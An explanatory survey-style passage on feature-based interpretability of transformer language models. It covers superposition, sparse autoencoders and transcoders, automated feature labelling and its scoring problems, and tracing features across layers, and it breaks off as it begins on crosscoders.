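# Feature-based interpretability across all layers of transformer language models: method and scope

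## What is a feature, and why study it instead of the single neuron?

Feature-based interpretability is a way of explaining how a language model arrives at its output by breaking its internal activity into features and working out how those features affect one another. A feature is, roughly, a pattern of activity that appears on few inputs and often matches something a person can name, such as the state of Texas or the end of a rhyming line. The approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. This field exists because nobody writes the inner workings of these models by hand. Developers design a training process that sets the model's parameters, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

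Much of this work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For a long time, its interpretability team mainly aimed for full understanding of this kind. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, largely towards research that could help with AI safety work within 18 months.

### From tokens to logits

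A language model receives text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. The models discussed here are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Each token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasize that the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. For example, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

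A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the output of one head at position *i* as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, which is either the current position *i* or an earlier one. The attention pattern $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The head computes these shares anew for each text by comparing the two positions through a matrix called $W_{QK}$. A separate, fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The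 $W_{QK}$ computation matches the two occurrences of "Aunt" and directs attention to the word after the earlier one. The $W_{OV}$ computation copies "Sally" to the current position, where it can serve as the prediction.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get one number per neuron, then applies a nonlinear function to each number. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second matrix converts the neurons' values into a vector that the MLP adds to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

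After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get the logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. It predicts the next token from the scores at the last position, since only that position has access to the whole text. A transformer without any layers could only learn which token tends to follow which, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything beyond that comes from the layers, so we need to explain what the layers compute.

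### Neurons with several meanings

The neuron seems like the natural unit for such an explanation, and early work used it with some success. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation and others that respond to dog heads in any pose. The weights showed how the network builds some of these detectors from simpler ones.

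Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it, whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts appeared separately, so the neuron is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them one at a time. The problem is worse in language models than in image models because neurons in language models seem to rarely match one clean concept, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

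### Features as directions

Combinations of neurons might match concepts even if single neurons do not. A combination in fixed proportions is a direction in the space of the layer's possible activity. The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

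Stated exactly, the idea is that a layer's activity is a weighted sum

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

where each $W_i$ is the fixed direction of feature *i* and each $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on the present input. This makes two claims. Activity splits into parts that one can understand independently, and the parts combine by addition. Neither is obviously true, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that some models represent some things in other ways. But there is a good reason to expect a lot of linear structure. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction.

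A neuron with a single clear meaning is then a special case, a direction that lies along one axis. In the residual stream, there is no reason to single out such directions, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different values along each axis.

### Three features in two dimensions

If feature directions must all be perpendicular, a layer can have no more features than dimensions. The model above has 4,096 dimensions per layer, which is very few for everything a language model can write about. The superposition hypothesis is that models get around this limit by using directions that overlap. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so far more features than dimensions can fit if some overlap is allowed. The overlap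 causes interference, because an active feature also registers faintly along every direction that overlaps with its own.

Researchers had speculated about superposition before 2022. What Elhage and colleagues added was a network small enough to show it happening. Their toy model takes a list of feature values *x*, squeezes it into fewer dimensions as $h = Wx$, and tries to recover the list as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

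Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and *b* is an adjustable offset.

Take three features, two dimensions and no offset. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad W_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The model reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. A direction's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other two is cos 120° = −0.5.

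| Features active (at strength 1) | Stored vector | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so two dimensions can store three features and recover the active one perfectly. When two are active, each interferes with the other, and both are recovered at half their true strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel to zero. No better method of reading the stored vector could fix this, because different inputs can produce the same vector. For example, the first feature alone at strength 0.5 produces exactly the same vector as the three features at strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

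The triangular arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely coincide. If each is active independently with probability *p*, then among inputs that activate any feature, more than half activate at least two when *p* = 0.5, but only about one in twenty do when *p* = 0.05. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, always guessing its average value. If features are either off or at strength 1, the expected squared error is $1.5p^2(1+p)$ for the triangle and $p(1-p)$ for dropping a feature. The triangle has the lower error whenever *p* is below one third, and at *p* = 0.05 its error is about one twelfth as large. Sparsity matters so much to the whole approach because it keeps the error from overlapping directions small.

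The same triangle also explains polysemantic neurons. If we treat the first coordinate of the stored vector as a neuron, its value is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so the neuron responds to all three features and doesn't represent any single one.

Networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same setup with equally important features, and restates the basic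 constraint that once a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap.

These results show that superposition can occur in networks designed to encourage it. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real models. Superposition is plausible in a large transformer because many neurons must communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one. But this argument is based on limited space, not on observed features. Some also doubt the original evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now attributes the mixed neurons of InceptionV1 to flaws in that network's architecture.

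If the hypothesis is right, superposition makes connections between features harder to trace. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. Some of the connections a researcher measures will then be by-products of the packing, like the −0.5s in the table, and serve no useful function in the model.

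### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in their toy-model paper. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would qualify as much as either concept alone. It could be a property that humans understand, but that would exclude anything a protein-folding model has discovered that chemists have not. Or it could be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third definition, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still considered satisfying formal definitions hard to find.

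In practice, researchers define features by the method they use to find them. They train a small auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, on a layer's activity. The network learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, of which only a few are active on any given token. Each direction counts as a feature. Some researchers prefer to call these directions latents and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) keeps "feature" because the word better conveys the directions' role in a computation. The distinction matters more than the word, because a learned direction may not match anything the model uses, and the label a person gives it, such as "Texas", may also be wrong.

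### Circuits and the four steps

Even a perfect dictionary of features would only list them, without showing how they interact. Explaining a computation requires a circuit, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues defined as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, for example, a circuit builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows.

The research programme that follows has four steps. Researchers decompose the model's activity into features, describe each feature by finding out what activates it and what it does, and connect the features by calculating how strongly each one drives the others. They then validate the resulting account against the real model's behaviour, and go back to an earlier step if it fails. Sharkey and colleagues count three steps because they treat connections as part of the description. Here, connection is a separate step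 because it requires different mathematics and introduces its own errors.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They decomposed the model's activity on this prompt into features and labelled groups of them "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The calculated connections ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together towards "say Austin". To test these connections, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

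If the researchers had built a dictionary for only one middle layer, they might well have found "Texas" among the active features, which is informative because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. But they could not have determined from that dictionary whether "Dallas" had produced "Texas", or whether anything later in the model used it. The second gap is serious here because Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also has a shortcut to the answer, which runs alongside the two-step route. In principle, the shortcut could have produced the answer while "Texas" was active but had no effect on it.

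Adding the next layer up would not be enough either, because the residual stream keeps a running sum that lets a layer read what any earlier layer wrote. Some representations may also be spread over several layers. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence of this in language models, and if so, a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of each such representation.

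## How are the features of a single layer found and labelled?

Methods that cover several layers use the same parts as single-layer methods, and these parts are easiest to understand one layer at a time. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the layer's activity $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes how strongly each of $M$ features is active:

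$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder then tries to recover the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's strength. $M$ is much larger than $n$. For example, Der, Kamath and Thompson trained an SAE with 32,768 features on a layer with 3,584 dimensions in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026).

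Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss over a large body of text:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The triangle from the toy model shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions sum to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals $W_1$ and also $1.5W_1 + 0.5W_2 + 0.5W_3$. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty is lower for the first, which has one active feature instead of three.

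The penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Four features pointing along the positive and negative axes could rebuild any vector in the plane, but two of them would have to be active to produce $W_2$ or $W_3$, while the triangle needs only one active feature for each. If a layer's activity consists of a few features at a time, a dictionary that contains those features should rebuild it with the smallest penalty.

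### Which features count as active

Early SAEs used the ReLU for $\sigma$ and an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the strengths. This makes the strengths too small. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and the strength that would rebuild the activity best is $a$. Training minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature that should have strength 1 gets strength 0.9.

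A penalty on the number of active features, known as the L0 penalty, avoids this shrinkage. It adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active feature, whatever its strength, while leaving a feature of strength $a$ inactive adds $a^2$ in reconstruction error. The best activation is therefore the full strength $a$ if $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and zero otherwise.

The JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below, and each feature learns its own threshold. A tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues solved this in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) with an approximate gradient, which let them train on L0 directly.

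TopK is a simpler option that keeps the *k* largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The table compares the three functions on two invented tokens, with *k* = 2 and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 for every feature.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the function | 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 |
| ReLU | 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 |
| TopK | 0, 0.3, 1.5 | 0, 0.9, 1.5 |
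| JumpReLU | 0, 0, 1.5 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.5 |

TopK uses two features for each token, whether or not both are needed. JumpReLU uses one for the first token and three for the second. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, also lets the number vary between tokens, because it fixes only the average over a batch.

### Sparsity against accuracy

L0 also measures the average number of features active per token. Allowing more features lowers the reconstruction error but leaves a person with more to read. The SAE that Der and colleagues trained uses 128 features per token on average, and its squared error is still 16% of the squared size of the activity.

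We can't tell from that figure whether the missing 16% matters to the model. To find out, researchers put the rebuilt activity back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. The two measures can give different results. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that SAEs on the residual stream left about the same share of activity unexplained as SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, but harmed the model's predictions more. They think this is probably because a single layer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is small overall. An error in the stream itself affects everything that later layers read.

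The evidence on whether sparser features are easier to understand is mixed. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs on a small model, Pythia-160M. Going from 32 to 64 active features reduced the increase in prediction loss from 1.10% to 0.79%, but a score for how well labels fit the features fell from 75% to 72%. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in newer SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, having more active features (a higher L0) improved reconstruction without much effect on label scores.

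### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a layer's activity contains but not how the layer computed it, which is a problem at the MLP. For example, a hypothetical neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the strengths of a "Polish surname" feature and a "sports page" feature. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 has no effect if $q$ is 0, but raises the neuron's output by 1 if $q$ is 1. The influence of "Polish surname" therefore depends on the rest of the text, and a real SAE feature typically acts through many neurons at once.

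Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that, with SAEs, researchers can measure the connection between a feature before an MLP and one after it on a single text, or average it over many texts, but neither method gives a general rule. For example, an experiment on one text might show that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP activates some feature after it. But English surnames might also activate that later feature, and the Polish-surname feature might not activate it on other texts.

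Their alternative is the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$$

A transcoder replaces the neurons with features. It might replace the neuron above with a feature for "Polish surname on a sports page", which reads from both earlier features with fixed weights and writes in a fixed direction. The nonlinearity remains, but it is inside a unit that a person can name. One transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one through the residual stream is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a constant, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Cross-layer transcoders also let one feature write to several layers.

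Prediction is a harder task than copying, and plain transcoders can pay for it in accuracy. In the Pythia-160M comparison with 32 active features, putting in a transcoder raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, against 1.10% for an SAE on the MLP's output. The skip transcoder improves on both by adding a linear term:

$$\hat{y}(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a transcoder without the skip term has to use some of its features on that part. Adding the term frees those features for the rest, and it reduced the loss increase to 0.73%. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss increase was 1.60% for the SAE and 0.53% for the skip transcoder. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit work. However, whatever passes through $W_{skip}$ bypasses the features and so has no labels.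 Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left its interpretation to future work.

### Where the dictionaries go

Gemma Scope 2 is a public collection of dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at three sites: the combined outputs of the attention heads, just before the matrix that writes them to the residual stream; the MLP's output; and the residual stream after the MLP. The collection also includes transcoders, with and without the skip term, that predict the MLP's output from its input.

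Each site has versions with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and with L0 targets from 10–20 up to 90–150. Four depths in each model have a wider range of versions, with up to a million features on the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues train towards a chosen L0 by penalising the squared distance from it. They also penalise features active too often, and a strong enough penalty eliminates all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

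The best site depends on the question. Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs for finding features linked to a behaviour, and the transcoders for tracing circuits. SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar features because the stream carries information forward, whereas SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones.

Dictionaries for chat models need further training, because chat models behave differently from base models, which learn from ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues start with the finished dictionary for the base model. They take user prompts from two public collections, generate the chat model's answers, and continue training the dictionary on the model's activity during these conversations. This is faster than training a new dictionary and makes the two dictionaries easy to compare. The method relies on earlier evidence that most features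 carry over from a base model to its chat version.

### Working out what a feature means

The features in a trained dictionary have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually begin with the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts can mislead, so Ameisen and colleagues also look at texts that activate it moderately or weakly. One of their features was active on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on the word "synergy". Someone who saw only the strongest examples might label it "synergy" and not understand why it was active in a prompt about basketball.

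The model's weights provide further evidence of what a feature represents. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens the feature directly promotes or suppresses. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder direction by the token embeddings to see which tokens would activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. A feature's connections to other features can also help to identify it.

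Ameisen and colleagues find two kinds of feature easy to label. Input features respond to particular tokens or closely related ones, and are common in early layers. Output features, such as "say Austin", promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. The features between them are more abstract and harder to label, because no short list of tokens describes them.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, confirmed this layout from the weights alone by checking whether the tokens most closely tied to each feature formed a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, features with coherent input tokens were very common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Features with coherent output tokens rose from almost none to more than half by the last layer. The exact shares depend on the cut-off for "coherent", but the output trend barely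 changed when Liu and Deng moved it. They also compared pairs of similar features, one with coherent output tokens and one without, by switching each feature off. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the feature with coherent output tokens changed the logit of its top token more, and the typical change was many times larger.

Some output features are almost impossible to name from the texts that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

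### Labels written by language models

Nobody can label a million features by hand, so researchers use language models for most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran text through the model being studied and collected 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They marked the active tokens, included their activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

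The choice of excerpts affects the label. Labels based only on the strongest excerpts were concise and specific but did not fit the weaker ones, while those based on the whole range fitted more excerpts but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A common compromise is to mix the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model gets up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the range.

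A label is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by asking a second model to predict the feature's behaviour from the label alone. There are several versions of this test:

- In simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- In detection, it decides which of several texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
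- In intervention scoring, which suits output features, researchers change the feature's activity while the model writes, and measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection.

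### How far to trust the scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) later cast doubt on these numbers by scoring the same features repeatedly while varying the body of text, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. When examples were redrawn from the same texts, the ten features that scored best on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human judgements, changed substantially when the label was reworded.

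Another weakness of fuzzing is that the number of marks can reveal whether a text activates the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. The software that builds the tests puts an average of 3.6 marks on texts that do not activate the feature and 1.9 on texts that do. A rule that only counts marks can therefore score 97% without using the label or the text's content, if it is given the number of marks on the non-activating texts. Language models that read both the label and the text scored 84%.

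The labels still carry some information. On ordinary stretches of text, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' activity, compared with 0.01 for predictions from shuffled labels. Chen found no sign that the scoring models were counting marks, and one model's scores held steady after the cue was gone. But a fuzzing score of 84% is poor evidence of how much information the labels carry.

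The claim that transcoder features are easier to interpret than SAE features calls for similar caution. In the automated comparison on Pythia-160M, transcoder features scored 85% against 75% on fuzzing and 79% against 70% on detection. Skip transcoders outscored SAEs on every model tested, so the advantage is probably not due to chance. But when Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features of each kind by hand, without knowing which was which, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, which is hardly a difference. The two comparisons also used different kinds of SAE, since those in the hand comparison read the MLP's input and those in the automated one read its output.

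All of these tests start from texts already known to activate the feature or leave it inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) instead generates new texts that fit a feature's pattern and checks whether they activate it. Human judges reviewed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from texts that do activate it, close to the 83% for genuine examples. A label can therefore describe a feature's known examples well even though the feature fails to activate on many other texts that fit the label.

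### Human labels and machine labels

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels when they studied a circuit, but generally found human ones "more reliable". A person working on a circuit can also use the feature's connections and its role in the prompt, while an automated labeller is usually given only a set of excerpts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the worry that a tidy automated description may hide strange activations that a person would notice in the raw examples.

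In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, including 103 (about three quarters) of the 138 that the panel accepted. The panel rejected almost two thirds of the features that the model accepted.

However, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as labels by a person, though the comparison used automated scores, which have known problems. The language models in these studies also date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much more capable, so the human advantage may well have shrunk.

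*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without using excerpts. It adds a feature's decoder direction to the activity of a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe that direction in words. With the largest Gemma 3 model and a dictionary about a quarter of the way up its layers, the descriptions agreed with existing labels for 52% of new features, or 56% when only the best existing labels counted. Agreement fell to about 25% near the top of that model and to around 5% near the top of the smallest. The existing labels come from excerpts, so agreement with them does not prove that a description is right.

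### Features for longer stretches of text

Even a correct label may describe something too narrow to be useful. A 250-token reply with 128 active features per token produces 32,000 feature activations, many of which concern spelling, grammar or a particular word. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this as a practical obstacle for researchers who want to know why a model behaved badly in a long conversation.

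Der and colleagues tried a simple remedy in June 2026. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, and train an SAE to rebuild the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of token positions in the turn. Details that change from token to token largely cancel out, while a topic or tone that persists through the turn remains. The result is about 128 features for the whole turn, whatever its length.

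In one example, an assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. The ordinary SAE's features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to show the contrast, so their tests on 2,000 unseen turns are better evidence. They gave a language model a structured summary of a turn and asked which list of features described it more completely. The model chose the turn-averaged list over a list of the ordinary SAE's most strongly active features 80% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the turn-averaged ones, because averaging discards the distinctive words that make a text easy to recognise.

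For the same reason, turn-averaged features cannot replace ordinary ones in a circuit that depends on individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE to rebuild single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activity, which is worse than guessing zero everywhere. They also trained a nested SAE, in which half the features must rebuild the average and the full set must rebuild each token. It performed nearly as well as the specialised SAEs on both tasks, but its features described whole turns less completely than the turn-averaged ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) pursues the same goal with features for chunks of text and scores their labels on complete passages of 128 tokens. A label scores zero if it fits none of the passages that activate the feature, or if it fits all the passages that do not activate it.

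## How is one feature followed through many layers?

The residual stream carries information forward, so dictionaries trained separately on each layer learn many of the same concepts. A "Texas" feature that first appears at layer 5 is still present at layers 6, 7 and 8, where each layer's dictionary can learn it again.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical circuit. Two features are present across five layers, and MLPs combine them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries for each layer need 13 features in total to describe this: ten for the first two and three for the third. Most of the connections between these 13 only show a feature causing itself one layer later. The ideal description has three features, with a connection from each of the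 first two to the third.

The same problem occurs in real circuits. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* that graphs of connected features quickly grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because similar features appear at several layers.

### Why layers repeat one another

The running sum explains why dictionaries of the residual stream overlap, but not why transcoders also overlap, since a transcoder describes only what one MLP adds. Transcoders overlap partly because of amplification. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the length (norm) of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner had observed this growth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, and Ameisen and colleagues saw it in their own 18-layer research model.

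The growth matters because the model rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose a feature has strength 2 when the stream's norm is 10, so it makes up 20% of what the next layer reads. If the norm later reaches 40 and nothing has strengthened the feature, its share falls to 5%. To keep it at 20%, the layers in between have to add another 6. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that models clear out old information this way, by shrinking its share instead of deleting it. Layers must then keep adding any information that later layers still use, and a transcoder at each layer that does so will learn a feature for it.

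Another reason a feature can appear in several layers is that superposition may extend across them. Two neighbouring layers read almost the same residual stream, so they can work almost in parallel. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, some neurons in layer 8 and some in layer 9 might each supply half of one feature. Each layer's transcoder would then learn its own version of the feature.

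A single entry covering several layers accurately describes a feature that merely persists, or one that two layers build in parallel. But when a feature is amplified, each layer strengthens it in response to what earlier layers wrote, so a single entry replaces a real chain of causes.

### Matching separate dictionaries

The cheapest remedy is to keep the separate dictionaries and work out which features correspond. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat the dictionaries of two layers as the same list in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering $\pi$ that makes the paired decoder directions as close as possible:

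$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \|d^{A}_i - d^{B}_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

Here $d^A_i$ is the direction of feature *i* at layer A, and $d^B_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner at layer B. The full method also compares the encoders. It uses only the dictionaries' weights, so it needs no text.

The growing norm also makes it harder to match features across layers. The directions in these dictionaries have similar lengths at every layer, so the growth shows up in the JumpReLU thresholds instead. Balagansky and colleagues improved the matches by multiplying each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and dividing the encoder weights by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The rescaled decoder vector is what the feature contributes when it is only just active, on the scale of that layer's activations.

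A test of the method on Gemma 2 used a language model to judge whether the published labels of matched features meant the same thing. In the first layers, almost none did. The share began to rise after layer 10, and from there a feature's meaning stayed recognisable for about five layers. The poor early results may partly reflect the dictionaries, whose average number of active features fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. Dictionaries in which this average varied less from layer to layer gave better results.

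Another test skipped a layer by encoding the residual stream before it, replacing each active feature with its match in the next layer's dictionary, and decoding with that dictionary. Beyond layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But skipping the layer and decoding with the original dictionary, without matching features, worked at least as well, so the test mostly confirms that the residual streams at neighbouring layers are similar.

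One-to-one matching also assigns a partner to every feature, even one that a layer has just created. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They take a feature from the stream after a layer and look for the most similar direction in the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature along. If only the attention or MLP output has one, the feature is probably new. If both the earlier stream and one of these outputs have one, the layer probably modified an existing feature. They link these matches across layers into a "flow graph" from the first layer to the last. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, fewer features came from the MLPs alone after layer 18, and more were passed along.

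Laptev and colleagues then removed a feature's closest match from the model's activity to see whether the feature would switch off. This worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest matches, so similarity is evidence of a causal link. The effect was weaker when a feature had several active predecessors, and partial suppression suggested that the information still reached the feature by other routes.

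Similar directions are therefore a good clue that two features are connected, but they don't measure the connection. Comparing directions can also miss a feature whose direction changes between layers. Lindsey and colleagues followed features through an 18-layer model and found that most directions were far more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially. A few features lasted through the whole model even though their directions changed rapidly.

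### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. Its encoder adds up evidence from all of them, and each layer has its own decoder:

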